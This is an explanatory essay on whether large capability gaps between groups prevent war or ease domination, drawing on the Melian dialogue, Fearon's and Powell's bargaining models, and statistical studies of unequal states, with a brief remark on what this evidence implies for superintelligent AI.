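# Do extreme capability gaps between groups prevent conflict or make domination easy?

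## The question and the terms used to answer it

A capability gap is a difference in what two groups can do to, for or without each other, through weapons, wealth, organisation or artificial intelligence (AI). Scholars of international relations have disagreed for decades about the effects of very large gaps, mostly about whether unequal states fight each other more or less often than equal ones.

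One camp holds that peace comes from preponderance, a distribution of power in which one side is much stronger than the other. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski reasoned that the stronger side "need not fight at all" to get what it wants, and that the weaker side would be "plainly foolish" to fight. The balance-of-power school holds instead that only parity, or rough equality between the two sides, restrains each side's demands. Arnold Wolfers argued that a balance restraining every nation may keep the peace better than hegemony, even hegemony by nations thought to be peace-loving. Quincy Wright expected a world of just two states to be very unstable unless they were very nearly equal or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross.

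Both camps are partly right. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) separated two effects. A weaker opponent is more likely to give in to any given demand, but a side that knows its opponent is weak will demand more, and the opponent may resist the larger demand. Organski focused on the weaker side's readiness to yield, and the balance-of-power writers focused on the stronger side's larger demands. We cannot tell from this kind of reasoning which effect is stronger, and the statistical studies Powell surveyed reached different conclusions.

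### Melos, 416 BC

A famous ancient case shows both effects. During its long war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and some 3,400 soldiers against Melos, a small Aegean island whose people descended from Spartan colonists and had at first stayed neutral. The historian Thucydides presents the negotiation as a dialogue. The Athenian envoys dismiss any appeal to justice because they think it arises only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They still offer terms that Melos could survive, under which it would keep its land and become a tribute-paying ally.

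The Melians offer neutrality instead. The Athenians refuse, saying their subjects would see a weak island's independence as a sign of Athenian fear. The Melians then decide to resist, trusting in the gods, luck in war and above all Sparta, although the envoys have told them that Sparta will not cross the sea to help them. No help came, and the city surrendered the following winter. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists on the island.

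Thucydides was in exile at the time and wrote the speeches himself, so the dialogue is better evidence of how a perceptive Greek thought about unequal power than of what anyone said that day. The massacre is better attested, since other Greek writers also refer to it. Organski was right about what was prudent, since the Melians would have done far better to submit, but his argument failed as a prediction because they fought.

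The gap also does not explain the timing by itself. About eight years earlier, Athens had demanded fifteen talents of silver from Melos. The Melians refused to pay, and Athens did not press the demand because its forces were busy with Sparta. Athens was much stronger than Melos on both occasions, but by 416 a truce had freed its troops.

### Five outcomes for the weaker side

A much stronger group can treat a weaker one in five broad ways: it can leave it alone, trade with it, coerce it without war, conquer it, or displace it by competition. Athens in effect left Melos alone for those eight years, and the envoys had come to coerce it without war. In displacement, nobody issues a threat, but the stronger group outbids the weaker for land, takes over its markets or draws away its young people until the weaker group has little left to live on. These categories sometimes overlap. An offer to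 buy land looks like trade, but it is coercion if the owners expect soldiers to come when they refuse.

Only one of the five, conquest, requires fighting. A long peace between two very unequal groups may therefore mean that they trade on good terms, that one pays tribute, or that one is slowly disappearing. The terms "accommodation" and "domination" help distinguish these cases. Accommodation is a peaceful arrangement in which the stronger side leaves the weaker something of value, by trade, tolerance or law. Domination is lasting control by one group over another's choices or resources. It can occur with or without a war, and Melos would have been dominated without one if it had paid the tribute.

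One question about large gaps is whether they make fighting less likely. Another is whether the weaker side fares well when there is no fighting. Organski's argument addresses only the first, but it gives little reason for optimism about the second, because it attributes peace to the strong getting what they want without fighting.

### The bargaining range

Political scientists reason about threats using a simple model, whose standard statement is in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything; otherwise B takes everything. Fighting reduces A's payoff by c1 and B's by c2, whoever wins.

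War gives A a chance p of getting 1 and a chance 1 − p of getting nothing, so its expected value to A, after subtracting the cost of fighting, is p − c1. For B, it is 1 − p − c2. A will reject any share below p − c1. B will reject any division that leaves it with less than 1 − p − c2, which means any division that gives A more than p + c2. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between p − c1 and p + c2 to war. This set of divisions is the bargaining range, and its width, c1 + c2, equals the two sides' combined cost of fighting.

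If A and B are equally powerful, with p = 0.5 and costs of 0.05 each, war is worth 0.45 to each side. These values add up to 0.9 because fighting destroys 0.1 of what they are fighting over. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 leaves both better off than war would. Higher costs widen this range. In an example of Fearon's, two people are splitting $100 and can fight for an even chance at the whole sum, at a price of $20 each. Fighting is worth $30 to each person, so both do better with any whole-dollar split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

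The costs in this model are relative to the prize, so, as Fearon points out, a side with little to gain from winning has high costs even if it expects hardly any damage.

This makes war a puzzle. Fighting is always wasteful in hindsight, since the two sides could have agreed on the same final division and kept what the war destroyed. Many older explanations, Fearon complains, give reasons why fighting might look attractive to a government without explaining why the two governments could not find the deal that would have spared them both. Two answers have become standard:

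- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them, so talking may not reveal which deals the other would really accept.
- Commitment problems: a side cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger or no longer has reason to keep them, so its opponent may prefer to fight now.

The bargaining range also depends on three assumptions that Fearon names: that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize or make up the difference with side payments. He considers none of them especially demanding, though he grants that nationalism has made territory harder to trade than when princes bought and sold it. He also treats each state as a single actor, which sets aside leaders who enjoy the gains of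 a war while their soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Slantchev (2014) adds in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on the same model, that the range may vanish if both sides must maintain expensive armies to hold each other to the deal.

Melos fits this scheme only loosely. The two sides disagreed about how the war would probably go, since the Melians counted on Spartan help and the Athenians did not. But the Athenians explained their reasons at length, and the Melians' answer reads more like hope than like knowledge they were withholding. The Athenians rejected neutrality because of its effect on other islands, which a two-party model can include only as part of what Athens stood to gain by winning.

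Coercion without war is an ordinary result of the model, even between equals, so a side can lose territory while at peace. Suppose power is still equal and the costs are the same, but A starts with only 0.3 of the territory. War is worth 0.45 to A, so A would rather fight than accept the existing border. B holds 0.7 and could expect only 0.45 from a war, so B gives up between 0.15 and 0.25 to avoid one, which leaves A with between 0.45 and 0.55. Slantchev shows that at most one side can be dissatisfied enough to fight in this way, and that the other always has enough territory to satisfy it.

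### Two baselines

Saying that a deal beats war means comparing it with the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails, including what the other side can then do to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "no agreement position", the situation to which people return when they fail to make a contract. The disagreement point is very different from the no-interaction baseline, which is what each side would have if the other did not exist.

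In a hypothetical example, a fishing village catches ten baskets of fish a day. A stronger town nearby builds a fleet that can close the bay, which would leave the village with two. The town offers to keep the bay open in return for six baskets a day, and the village accepts, keeping four. That is two more than its disagreement point, the amount it would get without a deal, but six fewer than it would have if the town did not exist.

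Adding trade does not necessarily change this. Suppose the town also has better nets, which would raise the catch to fifteen baskets. If it lends them for a fee of three baskets and leaves the bay alone, the village ends up with twelve and is better off by either standard. But a town that can also close the bay could lend the nets and take eleven, and the village would still do better to accept its four baskets than to refuse and have two. The catch would have grown by half, with none of the increase going to the village. The village might get better terms if it had leverage, meaning something a weaker side can withhold from a stronger one or losses it can impose. Refusing to fish would give the village some leverage if the town depends on the fish and cannot catch them itself, but much less if the town has its own fishermen.

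Philosophers who try to derive morality from agreements among self-interested people disagree about the baseline from which those people should bargain. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected both James Buchanan's proposal, the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, and John Harsanyi's, the threat point, where each party does its worst to the other. Gauthier required a starting position free of any advantage that one party had gained by making another worse off. On that view, the village should bargain from ten baskets. *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016) objects that a rational person compares an agreement with what would happen if the negotiators failed to agree, and adds that the difference can be a matter of life and death.

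The objection seems right as a prediction of how people will bargain. If the fleet is already in the bay, a village that holds out for its ten baskets will get two. Gauthier argues that cooperation on other terms tends to be unstable and depends on things like ideology, entrenched history and differences in technology. But a difference in technology can last a long time, and so can an arrangement that depends on it.

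The no-interaction baseline is usually more informative for judging how the weaker side has fared. The disagreement point gets worse for the weaker side with every new weapon the stronger side acquires, until almost any concession counts as a gain. The no-interaction baseline is hard to estimate for groups that have lived together for centuries, and it ignores help that the stronger side could have given but withheld. Still, it shows what the Melians stood to lose. The Athenian offer was far better than the siege but far worse than the independence that the Melians said their city had enjoyed for seven hundred years.

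### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from their assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. They are useful for identifying explanations of war that overlook the possibility of a deal. Statistics on states can show how often states with unequal capabilities go to war with each other, but they reveal little about how the weaker state fared while the two were at peace, and they tend to omit peoples who were not recognised as states before they were conquered.

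Compellent threats are meant to make a target change what it is doing, rather than deter it from acting. The record of these threats gives a closer view of weak states that refuse to comply, but the sample is skewed because governments that give way before being threatened leave little trace. Bargaining experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees every offer, but the players are individuals bargaining over money.

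Histories of conquest and dispossession cover outcomes that counts of wars leave out, such as slow displacement. But it is hard to separate causes in these histories, because better weapons so often arrived with disease, settlers, money or local allies. Another source of evidence is communities of non-adopters, people who do not use a technology that their rivals use, by choice or for lack of access. Some have lived beside more capable neighbours for generations, but it is hard to tell how often this happens, because communities that did not last can seldom be studied.

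How useful this evidence is for AI depends on who is on each side of the gap. Unequal access to a technology among states or people is familiar, so history is fairly direct evidence about it. Nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. We can therefore only reason about that case from the models and from history, where both sides were human and had much the same bodily needs.

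## What bargaining models predict when one side is far stronger

In the bargaining model, a large capability gap moves the range of deals that both sides would accept instead of fighting, but doesn't shrink it. Suppose A and B are dividing a territory worth 1, and each would lose 0.05 by fighting. If each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, both would accept any deal that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 of the territory. If A's chance rises to 0.95, war is worth 0.90 to A and nothing to B, so the range moves to between 0.90 and 1.00. A peaceful deal is as available as before, but B now keeps at most a tenth of the territory.

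That tenth is the sum of B's chance of winning (0.05) and A's cost of fighting (0.05). As the gap grows, B's chance of winning approaches zero, and its share depends almost entirely on the cost it can impose on A. If fighting cost A 0.30, perhaps because a war would ruin mines that A wanted intact, B could keep up to 0.35 with the same chance of winning. But superior weapons often lower A's cost of fighting as well as raise its chance of winning, and both changes reduce the share B can keep.

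B's share also depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's version of the model, A can seize territory, and B must then accept the loss or go to war to reverse it. If A knows B's costs of fighting, it takes as much as it can without provoking a war, which in this example is all of the territory. In Powell's version, with the same odds and costs, B makes the decisive offer, so it concedes only 0.90 and keeps 0.10.

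Neither version involves any risk of war as long as each side knows the other's costs. The disagreement about whether large gaps are dangerous arises only when at least one side doesn't know the other's costs.

### Powell's model step by step

A starts with a share q of the territory and B with the rest. One side proposes a new division, and the other can accept it, attack, or reject it and make a counterproposal. Bargaining can continue indefinitely, with each side keeping what it has, but an attack ends it in a winner-takes-all war. Both sides know p, A's chance of winning. Neither knows the other's cost of fighting, which also represents the other's willingness to fight. War can therefore break out in this model even when both sides agree about their relative strength, contrary to the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars usually begin when nations disagree about it.

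In Powell's terms, A is dissatisfied if its probability of winning a war, p, minus its cost of fighting is greater than its current share, q. If neither side could be dissatisfied, neither can make a believable threat to fight, and the current division stays in place. If A might be dissatisfied, B has to decide how much to concede without knowing how much is enough. A larger offer makes war less likely, but a smaller one leaves B with more if A accepts it.

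Haggling does not help A. A dissatisfied side either accepts the current offer or attacks, because a counteroffer would prolong a division it likes less than war. B would also conclude from a counteroffer that A is unwilling to fight, since A neither accepted nor attacked, and would then concede nothing.

To get numbers, Powell assumed that each side thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If A is far stronger (p = 0.95) but holds only half the territory, and fighting would cost B 0.5, B could rule out an attack by offering A 0.95, which would leave B with 0.05. B does better on average by offering 0.70. There is a 75% chance that A's costs are high enough for it to accept, which leaves B with 0.30, and a 25% chance that A attacks. On average, B gets about 0.11 from this offer, roughly twice as much as from the safe one.

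Averaging over all the costs that B might have gives the overall risk of war. If d is the distance between p and q, the risk is d − d² as long as d is no more than one half, and it stays at one quarter beyond that. Four cases show the pattern:

| | A holds half the territory | A holds nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power (p = 0.5) | 0% | 24% |
| A far stronger (p = 0.95) | 25% | 5% |

The risk of conflict depends on how far the distribution of power differs from the existing division of territory. When the two sides are equally strong, there is no risk if they hold equal territory, but otherwise the risk is about as high as when one side is far stronger.

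The formula also shows how, in this model, the two effects that divided Organski from the balance-of-power writers compare in size. As A grows stronger, it requires more and B becomes readier to concede. While the mismatch is small, a B with low costs of fighting offers nothing beyond the existing division, so a stronger A means a greater risk of war. Once the mismatch passes one half, B makes some concession whatever its costs. Each further rise in A's strength then raises B's offer and A's requirements by exactly the same amount, so the two effects cancel out and the risk of war stays the same.

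The ceiling of one quarter comes from the particular assumption about costs. Even without that assumption, the risk is lowest where power matches the division, as long as neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Powell adds that this still holds if a side's expected costs fall as it becomes stronger.

This suggests that a gap is most dangerous when it opens faster than the division adjusts. Melos looks like such a case, because the truce had freed Athenian troops while the island was still fully independent. An old gap may be much safer, but only because the weaker side has already lost most of what it could lose. With p at 0.95, the division that reduces the risk to zero leaves B with a twentieth.

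Powell's theory may also help explain why statistical studies of power and war have reached different results. Most compared the two sides' strength without measuring how satisfied each was with what it had. Powell admits that his theory doesn't provide a way to measure this satisfaction.

### Why other models give other answers

In a 1992 conference paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that the distribution of power had no effect on the risk of war, because one side chooses how much to seize from the other. When that side becomes stronger, it seizes more, and the other side is as tempted to resist as before.

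Fearon's 1995 formula shows where this stops being true. Suppose fighting costs A 0.05 and B's cost could be anything from 0 to 1. If A has a 40% chance of winning, its best choice is to demand 0.875 of the territory, and B fights 47.5% of the time. If A's chance is 50%, it demands 0.975 and the risk of war is still 47.5%. Once A's chance passes about 53%, it is already demanding everything and cannot respond to greater strength by demanding more. From then on the risk falls, to 25% when A's chance of winning is 75% and to 5% when it is 95%.

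Under these assumptions, Organski was right that a very large gap makes war unlikely. But the risk falls only because A already demands everything and cannot ask for more. B rarely fights, and it loses everything whether or not it does.

For the same gap and an equal division of territory, Powell's model gives a 25% risk of war and Fearon's gives 5%. The results differ because a different side has to guess its opponent's costs in each model. In Powell's, the weaker side makes an offer without knowing the stronger side's costs, and sometimes offers too little. In Fearon's, the stronger side takes territory without knowing the weaker side's costs, and the weaker side, which does know them, decides whether to resist. Fearon's model seems to better describe a stronger side that can take things without first starting a war, for example by moving settlers onto land. Powell's fits better when any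 attempt to take something by force means immediate war.

In 1992, the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman reached a third conclusion, that war is least likely when power is uneven, regardless of how dissatisfied either side is with the existing division. In the relevant version of their model, domestic politics fixes each side's demands in advance, so a stronger side does not demand more. This removes the effect that the balance-of-power writers thought decisive. Powell objects that states do weigh the gains from a larger demand against the added risk of war. That seems right for most governments most of the time, though a leader who has promised voters a particular province may have little room to change the demand.

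Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, concluded that every position in this debate follows from some plausible set of premises. The models cannot settle whether large gaps are dangerous in general, only show which features of a case to look at, above all which side can act without the other's consent and how far the existing division is from the one a war would produce.

*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) examines a different mismatch, between military power and political power, which is the advantage that existing institutions give a side in peacetime, such as control of the bodies that allocate resources. In the paper's simplest model, institutions alone determine the peacetime shares, both sides know the cost of war, and that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A side with 95% of the military power and half of the political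 power attacks whenever war costs less than 0.45, so the risk of war is 45%. If it has 90% of the political power, the risk is 5%. The 45% risk is well above Powell's 25% because the other side in this model cannot prevent an attack by making concessions.

War is thus as unlikely when one side dominates in both respects as when the two sides are equal in both. This result may not hold when Herrera and colleagues let the two sides bargain over two periods and make the side with more political power more likely to make the first offer. If a war would be decisive, their equations imply that the side with less political power may attack even if its army is much weaker. It would suffer the damage of war only once, whereas in peace its opponent could use its control of the agenda in both periods and cannot commit not to.

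They also studied 325 pairs of neighbouring states between 1960 and 2011. The odds of a new conflict were about eight to twelve times as high under a complete mismatch as under none, depending on which other factors they controlled for. They present these results only as correlations, and they measure political power by a country's share of the pair's combined economic output, which is a weak indicator of who controls the terms of peace.

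### When the weaker side cannot prove its strength

Fearon shows that the weaker side, B, can't change the risk of war merely by announcing what it would fight for, when that risk comes from uncertainty about how willing B is to fight. B has reason to bluff, so A ignores announcements that B could make just as easily if it were bluffing. B can make its statement believable by doing something that a side unwilling to fight would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such steps can themselves make war more likely. Some small nations may even fight wars they expect to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue.

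The same problem can make a gap look larger than it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia turned down repeated offers of compromise, confident that a weaker country would have to settle for less, and Japan attacked and won.

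An enormous gap in strength makes this mistake less likely, since both sides can see who would win. But it does not remove uncertainty about how much the weaker side would endure, or how much trouble the stronger side would accept to get its way.

### The passage from a small gap to a large one

The models above mostly hold the distribution of power fixed. While a gap is still opening, there is a separate risk of conflict, even when neither side has private information.

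Suppose A and B share 1 unit in every period, and each values a unit in the next period at 0.9 of a unit now. An endless stream of whole units is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. B is in decline. If it fights now, it has a 0.4 chance of winning the whole stream, and the war takes 0.1 per period from each side from then on. Fighting now is worth (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 3 to B.

From the next period on, B's chance of winning will be only 0.05. A war would then be worth less than nothing to B, so A will demand everything and B will give in. To keep the peace, A can at most hand over the entire unit today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B, and B fights because war today is worth more.

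Both sides would have preferred a deal to war. If A gave B 0.4 units in every period, B would have 4 instead of 3, and A would have 6 instead of the 5 it can expect from a war. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to keep making these transfers, and B knows this. Fearon argues that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

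A could promise to take less after the shift, but Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* shows that a rising side can credibly promise only so much. After the shift, A could secure (0.95 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 8.5 of the 10 units by fighting, so no one should believe a promise that leaves it with less. B could then get at most 1.5 units, worth 1.35 today. Adding the whole of today's unit brings B's maximum to 2.35, which is still less than 3.

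Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows, in a single period, by more than peace would save. Here the amount A can secure rises from 5 to 8.5, which is worth 7.65 today, so the gain is 2.65. Peace saves only 2, because 10 units are available and the two sides can together expect 8 from war. Powell shows that the same condition covers weapons that favour whoever strikes first, because a side that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent.

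Real cases are rarely this simple. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war but was not enough to cause one by itself.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the worked example, fighting solves it because a single war is assumed to settle ownership for good. If the war ended in a truce instead, B's decline might resume, and B would have suffered the losses of war for only a short delay.

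### What would remove the problem

Suppose B's chance of winning falls from 0.40 to 0.05 in seven equal steps instead of one. A can now keep the peace by giving B 0.75 in the first period, 0.70 in the second and so on down to 0.50 in the sixth. B does as well by accepting each offer as by fighting, and A does better. From the seventh period on, B gets no share of what the two sides produce and is too weak to resist. At the outset, the transfers are worth 3 to B, the same as a war, so the slower decline prevents the fighting without making B better off.

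Binding terms would help B more. If A could bind itself, any permanent arrangement giving B between 0.3 and 0.5 per period would be better than war for both sides. This is the bargaining range from the start of the example, and B would keep its share after losing its power.

The usual way to make terms binding is to have a third party enforce them. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who each have reason to shoot the other in the back if there is no sheriff. The enforcer must be able and willing to act against the rising side, and this becomes harder to arrange as that side's lead grows.

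A could also give up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that under the old European practice of compensation, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, which made a preventive attack less attractive. In the example, B would not fight if an agreement kept its chance of winning at about a third or more. The agreement would also protect B, because B would still have something to bargain with.

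### Concessions that make the next demand stronger

The deal itself can also shift power. A weaker side that gives up a fortress or a port may face a larger demand the following year. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that the weaker side often still lacks good reason to fight over the first small concession. If each small transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly, the stronger side makes a series of demands, each of which its opponent is just willing to accept. The weaker side may then give up its territory piece by piece without a war.

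War becomes possible when transferring a little land abruptly changes each side's chance of winning, as when the land includes a mountain pass. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump can be enough. Powell traces this to the way Fearon counted war's losses, which makes them almost negligible for very patient states, and to his focus on the case where the dissatisfied side makes the demands. If war destroys a tenth of all future benefits and the satisfied side makes the offers, the chance of winning must jump by at least 11 percentage points for war to become possible.

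Finland faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Although the Soviet Union was far stronger, the Finns refused. Fearon writes that they did so largely because they did not trust Stalin to stop there, and a war followed that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

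### Third parties, factions and removal

Powell's model has only two states, so it cannot represent weaker states uniting against a strong one, though that possibility is one of the main arguments for the balance of power. It also leaves out outside powers, which may protect the weaker side or give the stronger side a reason to make an example of it, as the Athenians wished to do at Melos.

A large gap also makes war less risky for leaders who want one for reasons of their own, a danger that models leave out when they treat each side as a single actor. Powell considers a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in office after a victory than after a settlement. Suppose its chance of keeping power is 65% after a victory and 50% after a settlement, the faction out of power always gets a fifth of the country's resources, and war destroys a tenth of what is at stake. If the two countries are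 equally strong, some divisions are still better than war for both the faction and the other country, but if the faction's country has a 95% chance of winning, no division is. The weaker side is seldom united either, and if the stronger side can make a deal with one faction of the weaker side, it may not need to satisfy the rest.

For a very weak group, the most important assumption is that the stronger side loses something on balance by fighting. That may be false if leaving the weaker side in place is expensive. Powell's 2006 analysis also shows that a state may prefer war when the cost of deterring an opponent forever exceeds the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. If two patient states together spend 15% of their resources on arms every year, and a war would destroy 10%, at least one of them would rather fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the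 cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

The stronger side might also want the land without the people on it. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1, A's expected benefit from B being gone exceeds A's costs of war by 0.1, and fighting costs B 0.2. If the two are equally strong, war is worth 0.6 to A, and both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.7. If A has a 95% chance of winning, war is worth 1.05 to A, which is more than the whole territory. Even if B surrendered all of it, A would still rather fight, unless B had something else to offer or was willing to leave.

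## What war statistics show about unequal states

Very unequal states have gone to war with each other somewhat less often than nearly equal ones. This difference is smaller than the difference between states that share a border and those that don't, and scholars still disagree about whether inequality itself makes war less likely.

Researchers usually study this question by listing every pair of states in every year, such as France and Belgium in 1890, and recording whether the two began a war or a militarised dispute that year. A militarised dispute is a confrontation in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. Researchers usually count it as a war once at least 1,000 soldiers have died in battle. They then check whether pairs with unequal capabilities fought less often, after allowing for factors such as distance and alliances.

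The usual measure of capability comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of wars since 1816. The measure averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. If one state scores 6% and another scores 2%, their capability ratio is three to one.

Earlier scholars mostly studied the motives behind wars that had happened. The rarity of war became clear only when analysts included all the pairs of states that could have fought, according to an essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute. The Correlates of War data contain just 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 (*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, 2025). With so few wars, the results can depend heavily on a handful, especially the two world wars, which each involved many pairs of states.

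### How much difference preponderance makes

Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, some 200,000 pair-years in total. He tested seven factors that theory or earlier evidence had linked to war, including rough equality of power. Taken one at a time, most of them were associated with war in the expected direction. When he considered them together, six conditions stood out. In order of importance, war was more likely when two states:

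1. were close neighbours
2. had no alliance
3. lacked an advanced economy
4. lacked a democratic government
5. were not separated by an overwhelming difference in power, which he set at more than ten to one
6. included a major power.

A very large gap was associated with peace in Bremer's data, but four other conditions mattered more. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* repeated the analysis with newer data and with methods that account for how similar a pair of states' record is from one year to the next. The results were broadly similar, except that the finding about democracy depended on how Bremer had measured democracy.

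The capability index ignores the distance between states. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed that a state's strength declines the farther from home it has to fight, which he called the loss-of-strength gradient. Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, notes that researchers have used this idea successfully to explain how far states can project military force. If a state's usable strength halved with every 2,000 kilometres, a state eight times as strong as its opponent would have no advantage in a war on the opponent's soil 6,000 kilometres away. Some pairs of states that look very unequal in the data may be nearly equal where they would fight, and others may be at peace because the weaker state cannot reach the stronger one.

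*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that studies have generally overlooked this problem and reports that there is still no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to lead to militarised disputes.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies that Powell listed in 1996 reached conflicting results. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss found that an even distribution of power was more stable, while Woosang Kim and William Moul each found the opposite. Zeev Maoz found no significant relationship, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman. Edward Mansfield found that war was least likely when power was either evenly spread or highly concentrated, and most likely in between.

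These scholars did not all study the same thing. Moul looked at whether serious disputes among European great powers became wars, which leaves out any effect of a capability gap on whether disputes arise. Mansfield measured how concentrated capabilities were among the major powers as a group, so his curve does not apply directly to two particular states. A similar curve for pairs would be plausible, because at a moderate gap the stronger side has reason to demand a lot and the weaker side still has some chance of winning.

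The period matters too, but studies disagree about how. J. David Singer, Bremer and John Stuckey found that an even distribution of power among the major powers went with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Paul Diehl studied pairs of rival major powers and found nearly the reverse. *Understanding Conflict Trends*, a review of research for the US Army by Watts, Kavanagh and colleagues (2017), reports his finding that parity contributed to war before 1900 and preponderance contributed to it afterwards. With so few major powers and so few wars among them, either pattern could reflect the circumstances of a few large wars more than any general effect of power.

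Watts and colleagues find evidence for and against most claims about power and war. They also note that many studies include only major powers or neighbouring states. Such studies are poorly suited to questions about extreme gaps, since major powers are by definition among the strongest states.

One finding in their review, by Kevin Sweeney, may help reconcile some of the others. Unequal pairs of states were more peaceful than evenly matched pairs only when the two states' interests were aligned. When their interests clashed, evenly matched pairs were less likely to end up in conflict. If that is right, the general association between inequality and peace is a poor guide to what happens when a much stronger state wants something its neighbour won't give up.

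### A growing state and a stable gap

Comparing unequal pairs of states with equal ones does not show what happens when one state becomes stronger. In *Gravitating toward War*, Hegre (2008) treats conflict a little like gravity. The risk rises with the size of the two states and falls with the distance between them. Larger states are more able to fight and have more reasons to. He argues that this relationship is stronger than any other found in studies of pairs of states, and that most of those studies do not properly account for size.

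Hegre's results for the capability ratio suggest that unequal pairs of states are less prone to conflict, but power itself raises the risk. Suppose that one of two states becomes ten times as powerful. Purely for illustration, say that the wider gap would cut the pair's risk of conflict by a third, but the growing state's longer reach and wider interests would double it. The overall risk would then be a third higher than before. Hegre finds that the second effect is larger in practice, so one country's growth in power makes conflict more likely even if it widens the gap.

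The risk therefore depends on how the gap arises. If the weaker state shrinks, both effects should lower the risk. If the stronger state grows, it becomes more dangerous to its neighbours and many other states.

Other studies also link shifts in power to war. Diehl found that war tended to follow one-sided military build-ups that shifted the balance. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued that war becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state, and they found no such danger when two states were balanced without one having caught up with the other. Both results are consistent with a declining side fighting because of the commitment problem, but they do not prove this explanation, since the rising side might start the war because it now expects to win.

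Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, questions whether parity causes conflict at all. He argues that capabilities change little over time and that states tend to enter the international system in regional clusters. Neighbours that become states together also develop in similar ways, so their capabilities stay similar. Former colonies that gain independence in the same decade, for example, may be about equally strong and also have unsettled borders. They could then fight often because of the borders and not because they are equal. When Gibler accounted for the conditions under which states entered the system, the statistical link between parity and disputes disappeared.

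Conflict could also cause parity, since rivals often arm to match each other. Either way, making two hostile neighbours unequal would not necessarily reduce the risk of war between them.

### Testing the mismatch claim

In Powell's model, the danger comes from a mismatch between power and the existing division of benefits, so a test needs to measure both. William Reed, David Clark, Timothy Nordstrom and Wonjae Hwang attempted one in *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008). They examined whether conflict depended on the distributions of power and benefits together, rather than only on whether two states were unequal. However, benefits are hard to observe, and the standard measure of power turned out to have serious problems too.

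Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts who wins militarised disputes and found that it is "barely better than random guessing". This is a serious problem for tests of the bargaining model, which depends on each side's chance of winning. If the ratio is a poor predictor of that chance, a study that uses it has not really measured the gap the theory describes.

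The poor result may partly be because many of the disputes are minor incidents that end without a clear winner, such as a navy seizing a fishing boat. The total resources of the two states may have little to do with how such incidents end. The ratio could still predict the outcome of a war better when both sides commit most of their strength.

Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build an alternative from the same data. Their method estimates from past disputes how capabilities relate to outcomes, rather than assuming that each component counts equally. Their score improved predictions in many existing studies of pairs of states. Using this score, they found that conflict is most likely when the state with fewer benefits is much stronger than the other.

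This supports Powell's claim and fits the pattern Herrera and colleagues found among neighbouring states. It also supports Powell's suggestion that studies of strength alone produced conflicting results because they didn't account for how satisfied each side was.

### How often the stronger side wins

Once a war has begun, a large advantage in resources usually brings victory, but it became a much less reliable guide over the two centuries after 1800. The best-known count comes from Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), which covers about 200 wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. He compared the two sides' armed forces and populations, halved the stronger side's total to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if the stronger side still had at least a five-to-one advantage. The stronger side won about 71% of these wars, with a steady decline:

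| Period | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1998 | 45.0% | 55.0% |

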